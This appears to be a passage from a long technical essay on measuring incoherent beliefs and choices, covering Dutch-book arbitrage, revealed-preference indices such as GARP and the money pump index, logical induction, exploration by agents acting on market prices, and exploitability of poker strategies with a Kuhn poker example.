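The bettor is sure of at least 15 cents on total stakes of $3, or 5 cents per dollar staked.

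No other set of bets guarantees a larger profit per dollar staked. The forecast 0.35, 0.40 and 0.75 is coherent because it fits a world in which it never rains on both days and stays dry all weekend with probability 0.25. If that were the true distribution, the forecaster's price for every ticket would be wrong by 5 cents, so a dollar of stakes could earn at most 5 cents on average. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so it is at most 5 cents too. Five cents is also the distance from the original forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured by the largest change to any single answer. No smaller change would make the forecast coherent, because the three answers together have to close a gap of 0.15.

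Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two numbers are always equal.

1. Let the bettor's opponent choose a probability distribution π over outcomes instead of a single outcome. This changes nothing, because an average is never lower than the lowest value in it.
2. Let the opponent choose first. The minimax theorem guarantees that the order doesn't matter here, because the expected profit is linear in the stakes and linear in the probabilities, and both choices come from closed, bounded, convex sets.
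3. Once π is fixed, event i has some probability (Mπ)ᵢ, and a unit staked on the correct side of it earns |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| on average. The bettor does best by staking everything on the event with the largest gap.

The opponent picks π to make that largest gap as small as possible, which gives

L(p) = min over π, of the max over i, of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

### Other caps, other numbers

Philosophers had been measuring incoherence by sure losses, while computer scientists measured it by distance from coherent probabilities. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, showed that several measures from the two fields are the same. They also compared different ways of capping the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane capped either the total stakes or the sum of what one side could lose on each bet. Staffel capped the stake on each event separately. These caps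 give quite different results for the weekend forecast.

| Cap | Largest guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| $1 of stakes in total | 5 cents |
| $1 of stakes on each event | 15 cents |
| $1 of possible losses for the forecaster | 7 cents |
| $1 of possible losses for the bettor | 18 cents |

The last measure can be infinite. If a forecaster is certain that it will rain and also certain that it won't, a bettor can sell both tickets at full price without risking anything, so a cap on the bettor's losses doesn't limit the profit. Staffel's original rule allowed only stakes of 1 or nothing on each event, and De Bona and Finger showed that under this rule no Dutch book is possible against some incoherent forecasts. The 15 cents in the table comes from their corrected version, which allows any stake up to $1.

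When total stakes are capped, the arbitrage profit depends only on the forecaster's worst mistake, so it is a poor guide to how often the forecaster is incoherent. A forecaster who made the same weekend mistake about a hundred unrelated cities would still score 0.05. With a cap of $1 per event instead, the sure loss would grow to $15.

### Which questions to ask

Removing any one of the three weekend questions leaves two answers that are coherent together, so the arbitrage profit drops to zero. Adding a question can raise the score but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

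Asking about everything isn't feasible either. Thirty logically independent statements have more than a billion possible combinations of true and false, and the linear program needs a constraint for each one. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes the general problem in terms of a bookmaker and a bettor, and equates checking coherence with probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any distribution fits a list of probabilities for logical formulas. This problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

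*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that the problem is this hard. When every probability on the list is 1, a distribution fits the list only if at least one outcome makes every formula true. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Solutions are quick to check because a coherent list of m probabilities always fits some distribution that uses at most m + 1 outcomes.

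Small groups of statements are much easier to check. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, limits the bettor to groups of at most k related statements. With 100 statements there are 161,700 groups of three, and each needs a linear program with at most eight outcomes. For any fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of statements. This limit plays a role similar to the limit on computing time in logical induction. Increasing k never lowers the score, and a forecaster can pass at one size and fail at the next. The weekend forecast, for example, is coherent for pairs but not for triples.

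The tester must also decide when two questions are about the same event. Dragonevskiy lets the bettor trade across different wordings, for example by buying a ticket at 40 cents under one wording and selling it at 60 cents under another. One could object that wording can be evidence. If two authors disagree about a fact, a program trained to predict their text should answer differently in each author's style. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's choice of wording is not evidence about the fact itself. I find the reply convincing for a system that people consult for facts, but less so for one they use to imitate authors.

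### Sure losses, accuracy and separate decisions

A forecaster can be exposed to a sure loss even when it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but always gives dry weather a probability of one half. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet a bettor can guarantee a profit of 25 cents per dollar staked every day.

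Incoherence can still be some evidence of miscalibration. In another of Kato's examples, the answers are on average 3/16 away from coherence. Without knowing the outcomes, we can conclude only that the answers to each question, taken separately, are miscalibrated by at least 1/16 on average, so reporting 3/16 as the amount of miscalibration would overstate what the evidence supports by a factor of three.

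A forecaster could also avoid the loss by considering all the bets together and refusing them as a package. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that Dutch books and money pumps exploit only agents that make their decisions separately. On this view, the arguments support coherence only for agents that decide bet by bet. Software that answers each question in a new session is such an agent, since it never considers the bets together.

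### Purchases

Economists who infer preferences from purchases have a similar test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which rules out circular preferences. A shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable reveals that the first is at least as good to them. If a chain of such purchases reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, GARP requires that the shopper never buy B when A would have cost less.

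Suppose that apples cost $2 and pears $1 in week 1, and a shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. In week 2 the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost $8. The shopper has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, which violates GARP.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a counterpart to de Finetti's theorem. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function that makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. If there is one, there is also one that is continuous, increasing and concave, meaning roughly that it favours mixtures over extremes. To check, we look for a utility uₜ for each week's basket and a positive value λₜ for an extra dollar in that week, such that for every pair of weeks s and t

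uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − amount spent in week t)

For the fruit shopper, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Afriat also proposed a way to grade violations, now called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). We count an alternative basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP, so a consistent shopper scores 1. Each alternative cost 80% of what the fruit shopper spent, so their index is 0.8.

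Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, asked instead how much money an arbitrageur could make. Their fictional arbitrageur buys each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sells it to the shopper for $10 in the week when the shopper wants it. The profit is $4 on total spending of $20, so the money pump index is 0.2. For a longer cycle, we take what the shopper spent on each basket, subtract what the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices, add up the differences and divide by total spending.

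The two indices can give very different results. Suppose another shopper buys 10 apples in week 1, when apples and pears both cost $1. In week 2 apples fall to 40 cents and pears still cost $1, but the shopper buys 10 pears. The second purchase reveals a strict preference for the pears, since 10 apples would have left $6 to spend. Yet in week 1 the shopper chose the apples when 10 pears cost the same $10. This violates GARP, and the money pump index is $6 out of $20, or 0.3. The CCEI is a perfect 1, because with any e below 1 the pears no longer count as affordable in week 1 and the circle disappears.

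Andrews shows that a tester can avoid such exact ties by drawing prices at random from continuous distributions, as long as the shopper spends the whole budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. But as Echenique and colleagues point out, the CCEI would still reflect only the weakest link in a cycle. If pears had cost 99 cents in week 1, the CCEI would be 0.99, although the arbitrageur could still take about 30% of the shopper's spending.

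The money pump index has the opposite fault, because it can jump after a small change in purchases. If the second shopper had bought 10.1 pears in week 2, that basket would have been slightly too expensive in week 1. The purchases would satisfy GARP and the index would fall from 0.3 to 0. Andrews considers this a drawback for training AI systems, where a small change in behaviour should produce a small change in the penalty. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a stricter condition than GARP, under which an arbitrageur could still take $6 from this shopper. However, this condition relies on a utility function in which an extra dollar is always worth the same.

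The money pump index is also hard to compute for many purchases. Echenique and colleagues proposed taking the mean or median over all cycles that violate GARP, but a shopper with 26 recorded purchases has about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title, proved that both are computationally hard. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, instead estimates the index by sampling small sets of cycles from which all the others can be built. The estimates take seconds and are close to those Echenique and colleagues obtained by considering only cycles of up to four purchases.

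Those earlier estimates used two years of supermarket records from 494 American households. Of these households, 396 violated GARP, but the average index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Errors in the recorded prices, mostly from coupons, could explain violations of that size. When the researchers replaced the households' choices with random ones, only three or four households violated GARP. A shopper can therefore pass the test without being rational if the prices and budgets make it unlikely that inconsistent choices will produce a cycle.

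An agent might also have coherent probabilities and consistent purchases that don't fit together. Andrews suggests testing for this with a theorem by Echenique and Saito. Suppose an agent buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. In one round, rain tickets cost twice as much as dry tickets, and the agent buys more rain tickets. A risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility would do this only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the next round, dry tickets cost twice as much as rain tickets, and the agent buys more dry tickets. No single belief about rain explains both choices. Andrews grades such violations by ignoring small differences between payoffs, then larger ones, until the contradiction disappears. Preferring known risks to unknown ones also counts as a fault in this test, though some people consider that preference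 reasonable. An agent can pass all of these tests while pursuing terrible goals, so Andrews recommends them only as a supplement to other evaluations.

### Beliefs that change over time

A forecaster can have coherent probabilities every day and still lose money to a bookmaker who trades on more than one day. Suppose a forecaster with $1.20 gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.7 today, and thinks Friday's weather report is equally likely to be wet or dry. The forecaster would raise the probability to 0.8 after a wet report and lower it to 0.2 after a dry one. The average of these two probabilities is 0.5, which doesn't match today's 0.7.

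1. Today, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 70 cents.
2. Also today, the bookmaker pays the forecaster 50 cents for a promise to pay, on Friday, whatever such a ticket is then worth to the forecaster.
3. On Friday, the forecaster pays the promised 80 or 20 cents, and the bookmaker uses it to buy a rain ticket from the forecaster at that same price.

The forecaster has now bought one ticket and sold another, so the payouts cancel out whatever the weather. The forecaster is left with a loss of 20 cents from today's trades. This is a diachronic Dutch book, and every trade in it was fair by the forecaster's probabilities at the time.

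*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, a University of Oxford study from November 2026, works out the largest share of its wealth that a forecaster can lose in this way. The total variation distance D between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here D is 0.2, the gap between the current prediction and the expected future one. In the study, the forecaster must always have enough money to cover the most it might owe on contracts it has sold, without counting those it has bought. The forecaster here starts with $1.20 and loses 20 cents, which leaves exactly $1 to cover the ticket sold on Friday. It loses one sixth of its original wealth, which is D/(1 + D).

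No other series of trades can guarantee the bookmaker a larger share. If prices are judged by the forecaster's expected future predictions, only today's contracts on the final event can be mispriced, by at most D times the gap between their highest and lowest net payoffs. If the forecaster starts with wealth of 1 and is sure to lose L, the rule about covering debts limits that gap to at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives L ≤ D/(1 + D). When D is at its maximum of 1, the bookmaker can be sure of at most half the forecaster's wealth.

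Philosophers disagree about whether such a loss proves irrationality. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, argues that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, and that the Dutch book argument for matching one's current beliefs to one's expected future beliefs fails this test. Isaac Levi rejected all arguments from bets spread over time. Rabinowicz considers them stronger than arguments from simultaneous bets, because decisions on different days are harder to treat as a single package.

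The Oxford researchers also tested whether this kind of incoherence matters in practice. Many machine learning systems choose which data to collect next by predicting how informative each option would be. Three standard formulas for making this prediction give the same answer for a coherent model but can disagree for an incoherent one. In one experiment, a simplified Bayesian model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more. Its choices were worse than random selection when it used a formula based on its current uncertainty, but it did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model when it used a formula based on its expected future predictions.

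The researchers then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated problems. The same two formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and never disagreed for an exact Bayesian model. Because D is hard to estimate from samples, they measured incoherence by comparing the systematic shift in a model's predictions after an update with how much the updated predictions varied. More incoherent models tended to have more distorted rankings of the available data. But this measure didn't predict the size of the loss from a disagreement, which depended mainly on how accurate the model already was. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the loss from a disagreement was nearly nine times as large for the less accurate one.

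## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit without limit

The weekend forecaster could have become coherent by changing each answer by five cents. A reasoner with limited computing power can't become coherent about mathematical claims this way, because coherence would require it to be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved.

The standard rules of probability explain how to change our minds after observing something, but not after more thinking. If we can't say what a computer will output, we may not have seen the input, in which case we need to look. Or we may know both the input and the program but not have worked out the result, in which case we need to think. I. J. Good recognised this gap in the rules in 1950, and in 1967 Ian Hacking suggested weakening the Dutch book test so that a limited reasoner could pass it. Logical induction does this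 by limiting the bookmaker to strategies that can be computed efficiently.

### Prices, proofs and traders

The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at its own prices, which it revises once a day. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities, as with the rain tickets. The whole sequence of prices is called a market.

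Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that adds a finite number of sentences each day to a list of established ones. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The process resembles mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database. The reasoner must set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

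A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and satisfies the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The definition deliberately allows a plausible world to contain a contradiction that only a long proof would reveal, because a computer can check in finite time whether a finite set of truth values is plausible, but has no general way to check for hidden contradictions.

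A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on all prices up to and including that day's. For example, a strategy might compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive.

Strategies must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the size of an order. Consider a sentence that says its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit whatever price the reasoner set. A continuous trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must trade nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

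A trader's net worth on a given day is its cash plus the value of its shares, and it differs from one plausible world to another. Write Tᵢ for the cash and shares from day i's trades and W(·) for their value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, the trader can become as rich as we like while never risking more than some fixed amount.

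Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the most the trader can ever lose is the $4.50 spent by day 9. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's net worth on day n is n/2 dollars, which grows without limit. A trader can also exploit the reasoner by buying only shares in sentences that can't be proved. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is proved, these shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices never change, the trader can keep repeating the purchase.

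A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market relative to that process. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies this criterion.

The logical induction criterion is stricter in one respect than a ban on sure losses. A Dutch book has to win in every outcome, but an exploiting trader needs only unlimited wealth across the worlds that were plausible at the time. That wealth may exist only in worlds that no proof will ever confirm.

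### Computing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts.

The first part, the market maker, takes a single trader and sets prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell:

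new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1

The formula adds dollars to shares, but the mismatched units don't matter because we only need a set of prices that the formula leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the formula is continuous and turns each list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it can't make a profit in any world. For example, if a trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, the market maker sets the price at 60 cents and the trader orders nothing. If a trader buys one share whatever the price, the market maker charges $1.

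The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

To protect the reasoner from every trader at once, the algorithm combines them into a single trader and gives it to the market maker. Adding their orders together would not work, because one trader's losses could offset another's winnings. If one trader makes a dollar a day and another loses two, their combined wealth falls even though the first trader is exploiting the market.

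The second part therefore gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and is already down $6 in some plausible world. If it proposes a trade that could lose another $8 in that world, the algorithm halves the trade. If the trader's original orders would already have used up the budget, it may not trade again. A trader that would never have lost as much as its budget is unaffected.

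The third part adds the traders together. A computer can list them all by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any program that fails to produce a valid strategy in time. Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a given trader needs, so the algorithm includes a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader k joins on day k, which keeps the number of active traders finite. Very large budgets don't affect a given day's orders, so the sum over budgets is also finite in practice.

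With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2 in a plausible world. Suppose some trader exploits the market. Its losses are bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget makes the same trades and exploits the market too. The combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited winnings, and its other members can lose at most $2 altogether, so its winnings would also be unlimited. But the market maker has kept them below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

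Later work adds a converse, that every logical inductor has the same prices as some market containing all the efficient traders. In this market, all the polynomial-time traders trade at the inductor's prices on limited budgets, and one extra trader always takes the other side of their combined orders, so supply equals demand. The criterion prevents any efficient trader from winning without limit, so if we give each of them a small enough weight, their total winnings stay finite and the extra trader needs only a finite budget. This result suggests that an unexploitable agent is sometimes better modeled as a market of smaller agents than as one individual with a single set of probabilities and goals, which is how expected utility theory describes it.

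### Why a hard digit of π should cost 10 cents

The best-known consequence of the criterion concerns the digits of π. The formal example uses digits far beyond the nth. People often state it for the nth digit on day n, which a trader with time polynomial in n can calculate. Let Sₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ackermann(n, n) is a 7". The Ackermann function is 3, 7 and 61 for (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and far too large to write out for (4, 4). Each Sₙ is therefore easy to write down but, for n above 3, infeasible to check by day n.

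Suppose these digits are hard to predict, in the sense that one in ten of these sentences is true in the long run, and the same holds for any infinite selection of them that an efficient trader could make, including selections based on market prices. Then the price of Sₙ on day n must approach 10 cents.

Suppose instead that the price is above 12 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could sell shares on those days, and for every 1,000 shares it would collect at least $120 and eventually pay out about $100.

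To exploit the market, the trader must also keep its possible losses bounded. If it sold a share every day, thousands of shares would soon be unsettled, because the proofs arrive so late. In some plausible world all of those digits are 7s, and the trader's losses in such worlds would grow without limit. So it never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets at a time. When the deductive process settles a digit, the trader pays out if the digit is a 7, then waits for the next high price.

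The trader's settled profits average at least 2 cents a share in the long run, so they grow without limit. An early run of 7s can cause only a finite loss, and the unsettled bets can add less than $1 to that loss. The trader's net worth is therefore bounded below but not above, which violates the criterion.

The strategy also has to be continuous, so the trader can sell nothing at 11 cents, one share at 12 cents and a proportional fraction in between. Every sale then brings in more than 11 cents a share, so the average profit per share is still at least 1 cent. If the price is below 8 cents on infinitely many days, a trader who buys can exploit the market in the same way. The argument works for any gap, however small, so the price can differ from 10 cents by more than that gap on only finitely many days.

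This applies to the price of Sₙ on day n. The price goes to $0 or $1 much later, when the deductive process settles the digit. If an efficient method could spot even some of the 7s early, traders would use it and the price would have to reflect it.

### Other consequences

Many of the other theorems have similar proofs. To show that prices must have some property, we describe a trader who would get rich if they didn't.

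The price of every sentence converges. If a price were below 40 cents infinitely often and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price, and repeat. Each round would earn at least 20 cents, and the trader would never own more than one share.

The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. The price of a theorem approaches $1 and the price of a contradiction approaches $0. If A and B can't both be true, the price of "A or B" approaches the sum of the prices of A and B.

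Coherence in the limit is more useful because prices can become accurate before proofs are found. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof takes vastly longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Prices also reflect relationships between sentences early. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and this can be proved for each input but not in general, the prices of the three possible outputs for input n will add up to nearly $1 by day n, long before anyone can run the program on that input.

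If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. It could never lose more than its dollar, but in worlds where the sentence is true it would own an unlimited number of shares worth $1 each. No proof will settle the sentence, so the trader could never collect these gains, but they still count under the criterion.

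The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For example, each sentence in a series can be defined to be true if its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents, and false otherwise. The prices on those days approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be below it.

Self-trust means that today's price approaches the price the market expects on a given future day. The forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.7 today, but expected to give it 0.5 on average on Friday, lost money because of such a mismatch. A logical inductor may make the same mistake for a while, but the mismatch shrinks towards zero. In a conditional version of self-trust, given that a sentence's future price will be above 95 cents, its price today is close to 95 cents or higher. This can't hold for a sharp cutoff, because a sentence might be true exactly when its own future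 price is below 95 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a gradual cutoff.

The paper lists 17 properties that writers have proposed for good reasoning about logic. The algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and ten more follow. One property that doesn't follow is certainty about a general law after seeing every instance confirmed. For example, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic comes to expect that no proof of any particular length will reveal a contradiction in the axioms, but never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. No computable method can combine certainty about general laws with caution about unproved sentences and even a weak form of coherence. Because so many of the properties follow from the test of resisting exploitation, the test probably captures something important about good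 reasoning.

### A standard that no finite test can apply

The criterion is a very lenient standard for a working system. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set the price of every sentence to zero on day 23. Traders could buy shares in known theorems for nothing that day, but each trader would gain only a finite amount.

The algorithm can allow enormous losses. The combined trader wins less than $1, and its members lose at most $2 in total. So if trader k never risks as much as b dollars, its winnings can't exceed about 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 20 with a $10 budget, the limit is about $3.2 billion. Actual winnings may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't rule out any amount below that limit.

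So no finite record can show whether a system satisfies the criterion. A system might satisfy it after losing money every day for a century, or fail it after a perfect record. The arbitrage profit in the previous section, by contrast, can be calculated from a finite list of answers, but it doesn't account for how hard the inconsistency was to find.

The theorems give no useful deadline either. A proof that prices approach the right value guarantees that, for any margin of error, there is some day after which they stay within it, but puts no limit on how late that day may be. Even good prices can have a poor record in the meantime. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is entirely true or entirely false, depending on its own unpredictable digit. The right price for each sentence in a new block is 50 cents. After a block of a billion true sentences, nearly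 everything the reasoner had priced at 50 cents will have turned out true, and an observer would conclude that it was badly calibrated.

The algorithm also requires far too much computation to be practical. Each day it runs a growing list of traders, then tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. The paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm protects itself by simulating every trader on the list, which requires much more computing power than any one trader has. But a deployed system may well face opponents with more computing power than it has.

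We could reduce the computation by limiting the traders further. If they have only n² steps on day n, for example, the prices are less sophisticated but faster to compute. Training a language model's forecasts against a single learned trader is a much tighter restriction, and it gives up the guarantee against all other traders.

### Beliefs that never change

A reasoner can sometimes satisfy the criterion without doing any reasoning. Suppose the language has only one basic sentence, "it rains on Saturday", and the deductive process confirms it on day 10. A market that prices rain at $1 from the start and never changes is a logical inductor for this process. Before day 10, a trader who sells rain shares would profit if Saturday were dry, but only by a finite amount. After day 10, the price is correct and nobody can profit.

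If the process had instead announced on day 10 that Saturday would be dry, the same constant prices would have failed, because a trader could have sold a rain share for $1 every day from then on and never had to pay out. The prices passed the first time only because they happened to be correct.

We should therefore apply the criterion to methods rather than single sequences of prices. A method takes any deductive process as input and sets each day's prices using only what the process has revealed so far. It satisfies the universal version of the criterion if its prices are unexploitable for every process. The algorithm described above satisfies this version, since on day n it uses only the sentences listed by then. Constant prices can't satisfy it, because the same prices would have to be right whether Saturday is rainy or dry.

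In richer languages, constant beliefs have a different problem. Suppose the language describes an endless series of coin tosses, the deductive process never reveals any results, and the market keeps one coherent probability distribution forever. The first 20 tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a share in at least one of them must cost no more than about a ten-thousandth of a cent. A trader can go through the possible sequences of every length, spending $1 on each and selling the shares back the next day at the same price. It never risks more than $1. Yet when it reaches the cheapest sequence of 20 tosses, it owns more than a million shares, and its net worth in some plausible world is more than $1 million. This figure grows without limit as the sequences get longer, so the trader exploits the market even though it only makes fair bets and cancels them.

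The same argument applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor for arithmetic. Those prices are coherent, but a reasoner that started with them and never changed them would fail the criterion. One response is that the criterion is too strict, because it counts momentary wealth in worlds that may have zero probability. Researchers have considered a weaker criterion that would allow some constant beliefs. One of them has reported an unpublished result that the two criteria are equivalent, perhaps under some technical conditions, if we require a method to work for every deductive process. If that is right, it is another reason to impose that requirement, since the choice between the two criteria would then not matter.

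### When an agent acts on the prices

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions. An agent could use it to look up the expected payoff of each available action and then choose the best one. Traders could then harm the agent without making a profit.

Suppose a delivery agent chooses every morning between a bridge that takes 20 minutes and a tunnel that takes 40. A rich trader bets heavily that the bridge would take two hours, which moves the market's estimate far enough that the agent chooses the tunnel. Nobody finds out how long the bridge would have taken, so the market cancels all bets on it and the trader gets its money back. The trader can do the same every day. This does not violate the logical induction criterion, even though the agent wastes 20 minutes each morning, because the criterion limits only what traders can win, and no trader gains anything here.

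A proposed remedy is for the agent to explore by occasionally picking an action at random. If it takes the bridge, the bets are settled and the trader loses money on its false prediction. The agent must explore often enough to bankrupt any such trader, but rarely enough that exploring does almost no harm in the long run.

- If the agent explores on day n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the expected number of explorations over all time is only one. A rich enough trader can survive that and keep the agent off the bridge forever.
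- If the agent explores with a fixed probability of 5%, the trader eventually runs out of money, but the agent goes on acting at random one day in twenty.
- If the agent explores with probability 1/n, the rate falls to zero, while the expected number of explorations grows without limit.

The last rule works if all days are equally important. But suppose the urgent deliveries fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The trader can choose to bet only on those days, and the expected total number of explorations on them is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds two.

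To close this gap, the agent needs to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. It can give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. Each set X that includes today adds p(X)/k to today's probability of exploring, where today is the kth day in X. This probability falls to zero over time, but within any one set the expected number of explorations is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite.

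This guarantee has no useful deadline either. If the powers of two have a weight of 1%, they alone contribute less than one expected exploration until about 10⁴³ urgent deliveries have occurred.

Exploration also works only if the agent can recover from a bad choice. If one available action would permanently destroy everything of value, an agent that keeps trying every action will eventually take it.

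## Exploitability of poker programs

Two-player poker is a finite zero-sum game, so every strategy has a definite worst case, which a computer can find exactly if the game is small enough. This makes testing a poker program easier than testing a system against the logical induction criterion, because no finite record of trades can show whether a system satisfies that criterion.

A best response is the strategy that gains the most against one fixed opponent strategy. A poker strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus its average payoff against a best response.

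Poker players alternate seats, and one seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so the advantage cancels out over a pair of hands. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) therefore measures exploitability by averaging a best response's winnings in the two seats, which doesn't require knowing the value of the game.

The usual unit of exploitability is the milli-big-blind per game, or milliblind, where a game is a single hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand of Texas hold'em, and a milliblind is a thousandth of it. A player who always folds loses the big blind in one seat and the small blind, half as much, in the other, for an average of 750 milliblinds per game. Some papers add the losses from the two seats instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure. Timbers and colleagues,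 for example, list this player at 1.5 big blinds.

### A three-card example

Harold Kuhn's 1950 poker game is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player may check or bet another chip. If the first player checks, the second may bet or also check, which leads to a showdown. A player who faces a bet must fold or call, and the higher card wins a showdown.

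One of the test opponents in *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) is a "nit", which bets and calls only with the king. The table gives a best response to the nit, with results in chips.

| Seat | Card | Best response | Results against the nit's two possible cards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Jack | Bet | Queen folds, +1; king calls, −2 | −0.5 |
| First | Queen | Check, and fold to a bet | Jack checks, +1; king bets, −1 | 0 |
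| First | King | Bet | Jack folds, +1; queen folds, +1 | +1 |
| Second | Jack | Bet after a check, fold to a bet | Queen checks and then folds, +1; king bets, −1 | 0 |
| Second | Queen | Check after a check, fold to a bet | Jack checks, +1; king bets, −1 | 0 |
| Second | King | Bet after a check, call a bet | Jack checks and then folds, +1; queen checks and then folds, +1 | +1 |

The best response averages 1/6 of a chip in the first seat and 1/3 in the second, so the nit's exploitability is 1/4 of a chip per hand. Without its bluffs with the jack, the best response would only break even.

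The nit's loss is an expected loss. There are 12 equally likely combinations of seat and deal, and the nit wins the four in which it holds the king. It therefore wins one hand in three on average, even against its worst adversary, and might well finish a short session ahead.

To stop the bluffs, the second player must sometimes call with the queen. Suppose it calls with probability c. A first player who bluffs with the jack then averages

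½ × [(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−2)] + ½ × (−2) = −1 + (1 − 3c)/2

while checking and giving up costs exactly 1. Bluffing pays if c is below 1/3 and loses money if c is above it. At equilibrium, c is 1/3 and the bluff makes no difference. Similarly, a first player at equilibrium bets three times as often with the king as with the jack. A second player who calls with the queen is then right one time in four, which on average costs the same as folding.

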